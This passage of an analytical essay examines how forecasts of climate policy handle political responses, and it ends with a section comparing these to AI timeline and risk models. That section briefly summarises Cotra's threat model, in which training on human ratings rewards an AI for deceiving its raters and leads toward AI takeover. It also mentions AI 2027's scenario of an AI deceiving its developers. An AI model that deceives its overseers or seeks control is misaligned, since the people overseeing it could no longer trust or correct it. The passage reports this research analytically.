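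Besley and Persson argue that elected governments can't promise eight years of subsidies, so a country may miss a transition that would have left its people better off. A planner who could make that promise would not have this problem. A forecaster using a model like this would need to know how close the country is to the threshold and who is likely to win the next election. A few more heatwaves would matter mainly if they pushed the country across the threshold or changed who won.

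### The test of 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the world was about 1.55 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times, the highest annual figure on record. In 2025 the figure was slightly lower, at about 1.44 °C. The contiguous United States, Europe and China also each had their hottest year on record in 2024. If warming drives policy, governments in all three places came under similar pressure at the same time.

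| | Policies that became stricter | Policies that became weaker |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New emissions limits for cars and power plants (2024) | Early end to most tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars (2025); exit from the Paris Agreement and repeal of the legal finding behind federal limits on greenhouse gases (2026) |
| European Union | A target of cutting emissions by 90% by 2040; a charge on carbon-intensive imports from 2026 | Foreign credits allowed towards the 2040 target; carbon price on heating and road fuel delayed by a year; a proposal to relax the 2035 ban on new petrol and diesel cars |
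| China | Carbon market extended to steel, cement and aluminium; first target for an absolute cut, 7–10% below peak emissions by 2035 | End of guaranteed prices for new wind and solar projects; work began on about 95 gigawatts of coal plants in 2024, the most since 2015 |

For these years, the first section's worked example, with a response of middle strength (g = 1) and warming of 0.018 °C a year, predicts that policy should have cut emissions by about 1.8 percentage points more each year and should not have weakened anywhere. If people instead react to each year's temperature, the cut should have jumped to 15% in 2024 and dropped to 4% in 2025. Neither prediction fits what happened, because China mostly tightened its policies, the European Union tightened some and weakened others, and the United States reversed course.

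American policy did weaken in the cooler year, but the obvious cause is the election of November 2024, near the end of the hottest year on record. The winner had promised to undo his predecessor's climate policies. In 2022 the Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's largest climate law, by 51 votes to 50. In 2025 it passed the bill that ended most of the law's clean-energy tax credits by the same vote. The vice president broke the tie both times.

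The reversal is also evidence against the idea that a policy creates beneficiaries who then defend it. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compares counties that received private investment because of the Inflation Reduction Act with similar counties that did not. The investment had no consistent effect on how people voted in the 2024 elections for president, Congress and governor. The law should have been a favourable case, since it offered early benefits and had few direct costs. But voters may not have known where the money came from, or many of the factories may not have opened yet, so a law that lasted longer could still have built support.

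Two or three years is too short a period to rule out a slow response to warming. A rise of 1.8 points a year would be hard to see among larger changes with other causes, and Moore and colleagues designed their model to describe change over decades. But the period is evidence against using a smooth response function to predict what a particular government will do in the next few years.

The rival account also has a weakness, because an analyst can explain almost any policy after the event by choosing among elections, lobbying, energy security and technology costs. The account is more credible where someone could have used it in advance, as in the American case. In October 2024, a forecaster who thought the election was about even should have expected either continued support for clean energy or a large reversal, with roughly equal chances. A smooth response function would have given a single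 figure in between, which neither party was proposing.

If elections and technology costs determine policy, long-range temperature projections lose most of the damping shown in the first section's worked example, and uncertainty about politics adds to uncertainty about physics.

### The determinacy paradox

A model that completely explained climate policy would be difficult to use for giving advice. The economists Jagdish Bhagwati, Richard Brecher and T. N. Srinivasan described this problem in 1984 and called it the determinacy paradox. It arose in the study of trade policy, where economists had begun to explain tariffs as the result of lobbying and voting. An economist could still calculate that a country would be richer without a tariff. But if the model already determined which tariff the lobbies and politicians would settle on, it left no policymaker free to act on the economist's advice.

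In *Will Free Trade with Political Science Put Normative Economists Out of Work?*, O'Flaherty and Bhagwati (1997) compare advising such a government to "advising the San Andreas fault to be quiet". DICE avoids the problem because its planner is free to choose the emissions cut. In the worked example with a response function, temperature determines the cut, so an analyst cannot use the model to ask how much to cut. The analyst can ask what would happen if people responded twice as strongly, but O'Flaherty and Bhagwati regard this as exploring an alternative history, not recommending a policy.

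The paradox is the opposite of reflexivity: the advice has no effect, because the government was always going to do what it did.

One popular reply is to give advice about institutions instead of individual policies. Galanis and colleagues do this when they recommend that governments set money aside before disasters, so that rebuilding doesn't crowd out climate policy. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati object that the people who design institutions are political actors too. They cite a provision on bingo for senior citizens in New Jersey's constitution as a sign that ordinary politics shapes constitutions as well. They allow for rare exceptions, when the people writing the rules don't know what position they will hold under them. Disaster funds may come close to this exception, since a government that doesn't yet know when a storm will come has less reason to favour rebuilding over everything else.

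Another reply relies on models with several possible outcomes, like the illustration with a threshold for green values. If a country could end up either green or brown, perhaps an adviser can help it towards the better outcome. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati reject this as well. They argue that only one outcome will happen, and that a model that doesn't determine which one has left out whatever decides it, which doesn't mean the adviser has any influence.

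O'Flaherty and Bhagwati's own solution starts from the fact that people still have to decide what to eat for breakfast, even if a good enough social scientist might be able to predict it. They argue that advisers should likewise treat their advice as a free choice and ask whether it would change anything in a realistic model. Advice can change things if the adviser knows something the listener doesn't and their interests overlap. Advisers' interests often don't overlap with those of governments, so O'Flaherty and Bhagwati recommend advising citizens. In the model by Moore and colleagues, this could mean showing people how today's weather compares with that of fifty years ago, to counter their shifting baseline.

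The economist Avinash Dixit thought the paradox was false from the start. *Economists as Advisers to Politicians and to Society* (Dixit 1997) argues that a political game reaches its predicted outcome only if every player chooses the right strategy. Politicians therefore still make choices, and an economist can help one of them choose well, but the advice must account for how voters, lobbies and rival parties will react.

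In the model with a climate-denying party, for example, voters decide who governs, but Di Benedetto and colleagues choose the green party's programme themselves. This leaves that programme open, so they can advise the green party to replace a high carbon tax with a ban on new fossil-fuel plants and a tax on heavy industry. For the same reason, the model can't predict which programme a real green party would adopt. To advise the brown party, they would have to leave its programme open instead.

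## Expert probabilities for future climate policy

A forecaster who doesn't trust any response function can instead ask experts how they think policy will develop. In 2021 the research institute Resources for the Future published projections to 2300 that rely on such judgements. By then there had been a twenty-year dispute over whether anyone should attach probabilities to human decisions a century ahead.

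### The dispute of 2001

The IPCC published the SRES scenarios without probabilities, and in 2001 used them to project 1.4 to 5.8 °C of warming between 1990 and 2100. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected that people must assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. As the IPCC (2007) later summarised the argument, users given no probabilities would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume they were all equally likely.

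The choice substantially changes the estimated chance of high warming. A reader who spreads probability evenly over the range from 1.4 to 5.8 °C puts the chance of more than 4.5 °C at 30%. Another reader of the same report, who thinks the middle of the range is most likely and lets the probability fall in a straight line to zero at each end, puts it at 17%. The report gives them no basis for deciding which figure is better.

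Users invented their own weights. In 2001, two research teams published 90% ranges for warming: 1.1 to 4.5 °C and 1.7 to 4.9 °C. The second team treated 35 SRES scenarios as equally likely. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes a more consequential case. To estimate the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, the US government took five scenarios from a modelling exercise and gave each a probability of 20%, though the modellers had assigned none. Only one of the five included future climate policy, so US regulations were based on an implied 20% chance of such policy.

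Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the SRES scenarios, defended the decision to leave out probabilities. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes, "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". They reasoned that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated experiments and measured frequencies. The 21st century can't be repeated, and its emissions depend on choices that people haven't made yet. According to the IPCC, its report's lead authors agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was widely enough accepted to pass review.

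Requiring repeated experiments before assigning probabilities is too strict, even in physics. Scientists cannot rerun the Earth's climate, but they give a likely range for its sensitivity by combining several kinds of evidence with their own judgement. Scenario developers also make judgements about likelihood when they leave out probabilities. For example, when the developers of the 2026 scenarios dropped SSP5-8.5 as implausible, they made a claim about its probability without giving a number.

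The part of the objection about human choice is harder to answer, because forecasts of human affairs are reflexive.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Governments may behave differently after reading a climate forecast, whereas the amount of heat carbon dioxide traps doesn't depend on what scientists publish. In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) consider such behaviour largely unpredictable.

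A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose researchers publish a probability p that warming will pass 3 °C this century. Governments read it and act, so that the true probability becomes

q = 0.6 − 0.5p

If the researchers publish 60%, which would be correct if nobody reacted, governments believe the forecast and cut emissions, so the true chance falls to 30% and the forecast is wrong. If the researchers publish 30% instead, governments cut emissions less and the true chance is 45%. Only a forecast of 40% remains correct after governments react, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

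A forecast like that exists whenever q varies smoothly with p, but it may not exist if governments react suddenly. Suppose the true chance is 60%, and governments act to cut it to 20% only if the published figure is above 50%. No published figure can then be right, because any figure above 50% makes the true chance 20% and any other figure leaves it at 60%.

Reflexivity is different from a response to warming. A government that tightens its laws after a heatwave would do so even if nobody had published a forecast. To handle reflexivity, a forecaster needs to know how people will react to the forecast itself, which researchers have measured even less than the response to heat.

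One survey of ten experts is unlikely to change government policy, so for such a survey q hardly depends on p. Decades of warnings from the whole field have had more influence, but a forecaster can already see many of the resulting laws and take them into account. Reflexivity therefore seems a weak reason to withhold a single forecast, but it is a better reason for caution when judging old ones. If a warning leads governments to act and the disaster doesn't happen, the warning may still have been correct about what would have happened otherwise.

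Dessai and Hulme concluded that whether probabilities are needed depends on the purpose of the analysis and its timescale, among other things, and that any probability of climate change is "always subjective, conditional and provisional". They saw promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. Hausfather's ranges of warming for the 2026 scenarios do roughly this, since each range holds only if governments follow that scenario. Such ranges suit a government choosing its policy, but a port authority deciding how high to build a sea wall also needs an estimate of how likely the High scenario is.

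Others had begun to supply such numbers. In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and Bosetti (2019) asked experts how likely existing emission scenarios were. Resources for the Future asked experts to estimate future emissions directly.

### How the Resources for the Future projections work

Rennert and colleagues wanted a better estimate of the social cost of carbon. Because US regulators assess each new rule against a background of other policies, the calculation needs a best estimate of emissions that includes all future climate policy except the rule under analysis. It also needs to extend for centuries, since carbon dioxide stays in the air that long. The researchers built their projections as follows:

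1. Population. They extended the United Nations' statistical method from 2100 to 2300 and widened the range after nine demographers told them it was too narrow. In the median projection, population peaks at slightly over 10 billion late this century and falls to 7.5 billion by 2300.
2. Income. A statistical model fitted to 113 countries produced 2,000 possible paths for income per person. Ten economists gave their own ranges for growth in the rich countries of the OECD, and the researchers reweighted the paths to agree with them. The economists' views count for nothing in 2030 and for everything from 2200 onwards.
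3. Emissions. In July and August 2021, ten other experts each spent about two hours in a video interview. For 2050, 2100, 2150, 2200 and 2300, they gave a minimum, a maximum, a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of emissions. For carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, they did this separately for five levels of income. They also covered methane, nitrous oxide, and carbon that land or machines release or absorb.
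4. Weighting. The researchers combined the ten sets of answers, giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions.
5. Sampling. A computer drew 10,000 paths of income and emissions from the combined answers.
6. Warming. The researchers ran the paths through a simple climate model, while also varying how strongly the climate responds.

In step 3, the experts answered questions about a case called Evolving Policies. Each expert had to imagine how technology and fuel use would change, given their own view of how policy would develop. The result is an all-things-considered forecast that includes the response to climate change each expert expects.

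The interview plan in Rennert and colleagues' appendix also had a case called Current Laws and Regulations, limited to measures in force by August 2021. The difference between an expert's projections for this case and for Evolving Policies would show how much of the expected fall in emissions comes from policies not yet adopted. The published projections use only Evolving Policies, so readers can't separate the effect of future policies from that of existing ones.

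Keywan Riahi and Detlef van Vuuren, who had spent years developing scenarios without probabilities, were both on the emissions panel, where they gave probabilities for the same kind of future. All ten experts had experience making long-term projections of energy and the economy, which makes them good judges of what is technically possible, but not necessarily of how elections or legislation will turn out.

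### Testing and weighting the experts

Before giving their projections, the emissions experts answered 11 questions whose answers the researchers already knew. They had to estimate, for example, how much carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output had changed in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2018, and how far the share of renewable energy had risen in Portugal since 1980. They weren't allowed to look anything up. For each question they gave a median and a 90% range.

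If an expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the range, 45% between its bottom and the median, 45% between the median and its top, and 5% above it. The mismatch is

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ are these four ideal shares and sᵢ are the shares the expert actually achieved. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would, by bad luck, get a D at least this large.

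Suppose one of 11 answers falls below an expert's range and the other ten fall within range, five on each side of the medians. Then D is 1.4 and the score is 0.71. If two answers fall below the range, three fall above it, and the other six are evenly split, D is 9.3 and the score is 0.025. The researchers multiply this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that an expert can't get a large weight just by giving very wide ranges.

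Expert scores on Rennert and colleagues' emissions panel ranged from less than 0.000001 to 0.399. As a result, three experts received 78% of the weight, and the five with the lowest weights shared 2%. These weights make the panel about as diverse as one with four or five equally weighted experts. Even so, half the experts passed the usual 5% threshold for accuracy, compared with about a quarter of the 530 experts in 49 earlier studies.

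Weighting did not improve the accuracy of the combined answers, which scored 0.615 with it and 0.638 when everyone counted equally. Its advantage was narrower combined ranges.

The 11 questions measured how well experts knew the limits of their own knowledge of energy and economic statistics. None concerned a law, an election or anything in the future. An expert could be suitably uncertain about Portugal's power plants and still be far too confident about what Congress will do in 2050. A test on past climate policy, such as how many countries would have a carbon price by a given year, would have been more relevant, but it would still cover only a few years, while the projections cover almost three centuries.

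### Paths that never change course

To create one future, the computer picks an income path and a random number q between 0 and 1, then reads off the corresponding percentile of the experts' distribution for that level of income at each date. If q is 0.9, emissions from fossil fuels and industry are at the 90th percentile in 2050 and still there in 2250.

If climate policy is unusually weak in a simulated path, it therefore stays weak for centuries. None of the 10,000 paths has governments neglect the problem for forty years and then make up for it, or make rapid progress and then repeal their laws. This probably makes very high and very low cumulative emissions too common, as in Moore and colleagues' model, where the political parameters stay the same throughout each run.

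The computer also draws the climate's sensitivity independently of emissions. The projections therefore give paths that warm unusually fast no stricter policy than paths that warm slowly, even though an expert may well have expected governments to react to severe warming. In the first section's worked example, a policy response cancelled much of the extra warming from a sensitive climate. If real governments respond even weakly, the projected range of temperatures is somewhat too wide.

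### What the experts expected

*Will Nations Meet the Paris Agreement's Emissions and Temperature Goals?* (Wingenroth, Prest and Rennert, 2023) used the projections to estimate when emissions will peak and when warming will pass the limits in the Paris Agreement. The table combines its results with those of Rennert and colleagues.

| Question | Answer from the projections |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100, median | About half the 2021 level |
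| Warming in 2100, median | Almost 2.6 °C |
| Chance of staying below 2 °C through 2100 | About 20% |
| Year by which emissions have a 50% chance of having peaked | 2026 |
| Year by which that chance reaches 90% | 2070 |
| Year by which warming has a 50% chance of having passed 1.5 °C | 2030 |

After 2100, emissions on the median path keep falling slowly but never quite reach net zero. The path leads to somewhat more warming than the most common path in Moore and colleagues' model, which reaches 2.3 °C, but less than Hausfather's 2.9 °C for a world that keeps its 2025 policies. The experts evidently expected policy to get stricter, but not enough to meet the Paris goals.

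Emissions in SSP5-8.5 are above the 99th percentile of the projections until the middle of the next century. After that, some of the experts' paths have higher emissions than the scenario, whose extension reaches zero by 2250. The projections were strong evidence against using SSP5-8.5 as a forecast, five years before it was retired. Van Vuuren helped to produce both the projections and the decision to retire the scenario, so the two are not independent. However, *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* supports the same conclusion with a different method. It compares the scenarios with probabilistic runs of four integrated assessment models and finds SSP5-8.5 unlikely for the second half of this century.

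The experts disagreed widely, which the combined figures do not show. Assuming median economic growth, their individual medians for carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 ranged from 15 to 45 billion tonnes a year. The lowest is a fall of more than half from the 2021 level, and the highest is a rise of more than 30%.

Although their numbers differed, the experts mostly gave the same reasons for them. At median growth, they thought emissions would depend mainly on technology and policy, including whether countries met their Paris pledges. They thought slow growth would reduce emissions directly but also weaken governments' ambition. Several expected fast growth to raise emissions until about 2050 and then pay for a rapid move to clean energy. An alternative view was that people in a rich world might adapt to warming or stop caring about it, and so keep emitting.

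This disagreement has little effect on temperature for the first few decades. If annual emissions change in a straight line from 40 billion tonnes in 2020, reaching 15 billion instead of 45 billion in 2050 avoids a total of 450 billion tonnes. At the IPCC's best estimate, that avoids 0.2 °C of warming. The temperature gap widens after 2050 because emissions continue at very different rates. An engineer could therefore use either expert's figure when planning for 2045, but not for 2100.

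### Did emissions peak by 2026?

The Global Carbon Project expects fossil carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026. If they do, 2025 will remain the highest year so far, and emissions may have peaked by 2026. Wingenroth and colleagues noted that the International Energy Agency's least ambitious scenario in 2022 also had energy emissions peaking in 2025.

But one year's fall is weak evidence of a peak. Fossil emissions also fell in 2009 during the financial crisis and in 2020 during the pandemic, and each time they passed the old record within about two years. Part of this year's fall is probably a short-term reaction to the oil shock. The projections also include emissions from land, which vary from year to year with drought and fire. Emissions have been so flat over the past decade that a small disturbance can determine which year is the highest.

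A probability of 50% is also hard to prove wrong. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

Treating 2026 as the experts' prediction is also a problem because the earliest year they were asked about was 2050. Rennert and colleagues filled in the years before 2050 with a smooth curve that starts from 2020 emissions and takes account of the emissions trend over the previous decade. The date of the peak therefore depends partly on the shape of the curve.

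Suppose emissions start at 40 billion tonnes in 2020, rising by 0.4 billion a year, and are falling by 0.3 billion a year in 2050. A cubic curve fitted to these values peaks in 2024 if emissions in 2050 are 30 billion tonnes, and in 2028 if they are 36 billion. The expert who chose 36 billion may have had no opinion about whether emissions would peak in 2028. The projections are better evidence about the middle of the century than about the next few years, for which current laws, power plants under construction and election polls are more informative.

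### Counting damage and policy twice

Calculations of the social cost of carbon, like studies of the effects of warming, can count damage twice, because they subtract climate damage from an income projection that may already include it. Suppose an economist expects average income in 2100 to be $100,000 after a 5% loss from climate change. A modeller who doesn't know that the projection includes this loss deducts 5% again and gets $95,000.

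Rennert and colleagues noticed the risk and asked the growth experts whether two thought experiments would change their answers:

- People keep acting to prevent climate change, but it turns out afterwards that temperature, rainfall and the rest of the physical climate never responded to carbon dioxide.
- Scientists prove at the start that greenhouse gases don't affect the climate, so nobody adopts any policy because of it.

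Two of the ten experts gave new figures, which generally differed little from their original ones. Several others said climate change was a main reason for their low growth estimates but was too entangled with everything else to remove systematically. They considered their original answers good enough for the purpose, and the researchers used those answers.

The small corrections from two experts suggest that the error is modest, but they are weak evidence about the other eight. Climate change was the panel's most common reason for its lowest growth estimates. Those low-growth paths also contribute a lot to the social cost of carbon, so any double counting would be concentrated where it affects the result most.

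The second thought experiment is especially hard because climate policy has already changed the economy. Hausfather, Peters and Forster faced the same problem when they tried to separate the effects of policy from those of technology.

The emissions experts had the opposite instructions, since Evolving Policies includes future climate policy. A single path can therefore combine income projected without further climate policy and emissions projected with a lot of it. This mismatch is probably minor, because eliminating all emissions in DICE-2023 costs 2.7% of output in 2100, which is small compared with the uncertainty about eighty years of economic growth.

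An analyst can also count policy twice when using the projections to evaluate a new measure. Suppose the world would emit 40 billion tonnes a year without a global carbon tax and 30 billion with it, and experts think the tax has a 60% chance of passing. Their average forecast is 34 billion. An analyst who takes 34 billion as the baseline and subtracts the tax's full effect of 10 billion gets 24 billion, although emissions with the tax would be 30 billion.

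Rennert and colleagues' definition excludes the policy under analysis, but the experts gave one set of answers for all purposes and could not leave out a policy that an analyst would choose later. Their answers may already include that policy, so it could be counted twice. The error is negligible for an American fuel-economy rule, but for a worldwide carbon tax it could be larger than the uncertainty about the tax's effect. A modeller who added a policy response to warming on top of Evolving Policies would make a similar mistake, because the experts' answers already include whatever response they expect.

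### The Inevitable Policy Response

Investors also want forecasts of climate policy, because strict laws would reduce the value of coal mines and oil fields. The Principles for Responsible Investment, a network of investors backed by the United Nations, commissioned a forecasting programme called the Inevitable Policy Response. In 2019 its forecasters predicted that governments would act by about 2025, and that the action would be forceful, abrupt and disorderly because governments had waited so long. The forecasters expected pressure to build through the Paris Agreement's review of progress in 2023 and new national pledges in 2025.

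The prediction was wrong about the world as a whole. Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges. The United States reversed course, the European Union tightened some policies and relaxed others, and China mostly tightened its policies, but gradually.

Some of the programme's more specific forecasts have done better. It expected charges on carbon-intensive imports, which the European Union has introduced, and the spread of carbon pricing, which has continued. Most of the others, such as the end of coal power and of new petrol cars in leading countries, are for 2030 or later, so it is too early to score them.

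The word "inevitable" implies a probability close to 1. If we read it as 95%, the main forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Someone who had given forceful action by 2025 a 20% chance would have scored 0.04. A single event can't show that the forecasters were generally poor, but it does show how badly a forecast can score when it presents one political outcome as certain. The experts in the Resources for the Future survey had allowed for the possibility that policy would weaken.

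The forecast could also have helped to make itself true. If investors had believed it and sold their shares in fossil-fuel companies, those companies might have had less money for lobbying, and governments might have found strict laws easier to pass. Any such effect was too weak to produce the predicted response by 2025.

A supporter of the programme could reply that the response is late and that worse warming will still force governments to act. This may be true, but it can't be proved wrong without a new deadline and a definition of "forceful".

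## How AI forecasts set policy

Forecasts about AI also depend on how people will respond to the danger, and forecasters handle this in most of the ways climate modellers do. Some assume that nobody slows AI development, some calculate the best choice, and some give a probability that already allows for a response. Policy here covers more than a carbon price does, because the few companies that build the most capable systems can slow down or spend more on safety without any new law.

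### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, moved its forecast dates much earlier in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up the AI, even in exchange for the best human team in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They add a condition to the 2027 forecast in brackets: "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

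Their main evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues project this forward in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing and judging experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. A fuller model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. All these methods extrapolate technical progress, so the forecasts account for policy only through their condition.

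This makes it a conditional forecast, although Lifland and colleagues call it "all-things-considered". They probably mean that they weighed all their methods, not that they accounted for how governments might react.

The condition is easy to leave out. The post's own subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits it. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, includes the condition in the body but not in the headline, which says that a superhuman AI researcher may come next year. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, also omits it when he summarizes the forecast as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". The omission doesn't affect his first objection, which is that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report is no evidence about whether that automation would lead to superintelligence.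 Two retellings are too few to show how readers usually treat the condition, but short summaries of RCP8.5 also tended to omit its condition.

Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast assumes that nobody slows down, and they hope this assumption will turn out to be false. They call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. The same group had proposed in July 2026 that superintelligence be delayed until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The 2040 date is a recommendation, not a 13-year revision of the forecast. If companies do pause, nobody will be able to score the 2027 forecast, just as nobody can score a no-policy climate baseline once governments act.

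ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, states the condition right next to the result. "Absent any pacing", this variant of the AI Futures model predicts AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks in February 2029. It assumes that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a research result has real value. With the faster improvement that the AI Futures Project assumes, the date moves to June 2027. ronbodkin then adds a requirement that human researchers understand and take responsibility for the work, which takes up some of their time. The modeller imposes this requirement from outside, and nothing dangerous has to happen in the model to trigger it.

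A scenario can also include a reaction to danger that its writers chose rather than calculated. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In both, evidence emerges that the leading company's AI may be deceiving its developers, and a committee of officials and executives decides whether to continue. The writers chose the committee's decision, much as the developers of the Medium-to-Low climate scenario chose 2040 as the year when governments turn to stricter policy. Unlike those developers, Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is "predictive accuracy".

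In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. As the title indicates, she assumed that companies would take no special precautions against takeover, though they would correct bad behaviour they noticed in everyday use. She imagined a company that races to build powerful AI and trains it largely on people's ratings of its work. Raters make mistakes, so a model that understands how they judge it can sometimes score higher by misleading them than by being honest, and training then rewards the deception. Once the company runs many copies of the model in the real world, seizing control could serve the goals that this training produced better than obedience would.

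Anyone who cites Cotra's full title repeats its condition, "without specific countermeasures", but it is hard to tell whether that condition still holds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that 16 AI developers signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit and that companies have since published safety frameworks. People who accept Cotra's whole argument could still disagree about whether these measures are specific countermeasures.

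### GATE and the best level of investment

The research group Epoch AI built a model that looks much more like DICE. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, describes itself as an integrated assessment model. A single planner runs the world economy and maximises

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) · (c¹⁻ᶯ − 1)/(1 − η) dt

where c is consumption per person, β is the discount rate, n is the growth rate of the labour force and η determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. The planner can't spend more than the economy produces:

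L·c + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K ≤ Y

Here Y is output and L·c is total consumption. The other terms are investment in computing hardware, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as factories. More computing power allows larger training runs, which let AI perform more kinds of work. Output then grows, giving the planner more to invest.

The objective implies a simple rule for how much to invest. At the best solution, after allowing for the cost of expanding quickly, the last dollar in every kind of investment earns the same return:

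r = β + η · (growth rate of consumption per person)

For example, if β is 2%, η is 1 and consumption grows by 20% a year, that return is 22%. If new chips would earn more than 22%, the planner buys more of them.

The planner in GATE never has a safety reason to slow down, because neither its objective nor its budget includes any danger from AI. In DICE, by contrast, the planner cuts emissions because warming reduces output. Regulation enters GATE only if the user adds it, for instance as a cap on large training runs or a tax on hardware.

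As a made-up example, suppose AI can do 10% of tasks today and could do all of them after a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. In GATE, each tenfold increase in compute raises that share by the same amount, so each of the five tenfold increases adds 18 percentage points. A cap that stops compute growth after three of them leaves AI doing 64% of tasks. The planner then invests as well as possible under the cap, which is fixed and can't tighten after a disaster or loosen after years of safe operation.

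GATE therefore has optimal investment and exogenous regulation. Epoch AI thinks the planner's choices "may be a reasonable forecast of how the future may unfold" if the main markets are competitive. This is partly reasonable for investment, because companies look for the highest return. But the planner counts everyone's gains from research, while a company keeps only part of them, so the planner invests more than companies would. Users can correct for this with a setting that lowers the planner's return on research. Another setting makes the planner unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, which tends to delay investment.

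Both settings make investors' behaviour more realistic but leave regulation unchanged. Epoch AI also lists the absence of competing AI companies as a limitation. This is serious for a forecast of risk, since a company may release a system early for fear that a rival will do so first.

### When to stop

The economist Charles Jones does put the danger into the planner's problem. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that running advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g each year but carries a yearly probability δ of ending human existence. The planner chooses the number of years T to run it, and maximises

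e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of survival, and the second is how much people enjoy the consumption they end up with. Running the AI for a little longer is worthwhile as long as δ · v(c) is less than g, where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The planner therefore stops when

v(c) = g/δ

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Jones sets g at 10%. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and the AI should run until v rises from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, v rises one-for-one with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction.

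| Yearly risk | γ, how fast extra consumption loses value | Years of running AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | none | 0% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never turns the AI on. The cutoff is a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones calls his two risk values "completely made up", and no measurement comes close to distinguishing 1% from 2%.

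When γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption would give people only a finite amount of enjoyment, so the planner accepts much less risk. Jones finds an exception when AI also cures diseases and extends lives. These benefits are in the same units as the danger, so the planner may accept a large risk of extinction to get them.

The model assumes that somebody can stop, and it includes no second company or country that would carry on alone. Jones also shows that people would disagree about when to stop, because a poor person gains more from extra consumption and should accept more risk than a rich one. The model leaves out that conflict because it has a single planner, although the conflict could determine what governments do.

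Such results are fragile even as advice. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post that summarises Jones's paper for readers outside economics, adds temporary pauses to the model. According to a correction from August 2025, the code had been finding a solution that was better than similar solutions but not the best overall. With the code corrected, pausing is the best choice in the model in some cases.

### How much to spend on safety

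Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later revised with the economist Philip Trammell, gives the planner a way to make technology safer. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

δ = δ₀ · Cᵋ · H⁻ᵝ

where C is total consumption and H is spending on safety. Here ε measures how fast the danger grows with consumption, and β how well safety spending reduces it (in GATE, β was the discount rate).

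The rule for safety spending is easiest to see in a simplified version in which each unit of output goes either to consumption or to safety. If V is the value of the future, the planner spends on safety until

u′(C) = V · δ · (ε/C + β/H)

The left side is the gain from consuming one more unit, and the right side is the resulting harm to the future, since more consumption adds danger and leaves less for safety. If ε and β are both 1, the best share of output to spend on safety is δ times the value of the future, measured in years of current consumption. With a remaining risk δ of 0.1% a year, the share is 2% if the future is worth 20 years of consumption and 20% if it is worth 200.

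As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend a growing share on safety. Risk first rises with technology and then falls. Jones says Aschenbrenner described the dangerous middle period as a "time of perils", when people have powerful technology but are still too poor to spend enough on safety. Aschenbrenner and Trammell argue that faster growth can reduce the total risk by getting the world through this period sooner. But if danger grows with consumption much faster than safety spending can reduce it, the catastrophe eventually happens anyway.

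Safety spending in this model responds to danger, but it is chosen by a planner who knows the risk formula and cares about the whole future. Anyone who uses it as a forecast assumes that governments will spend the right amount.

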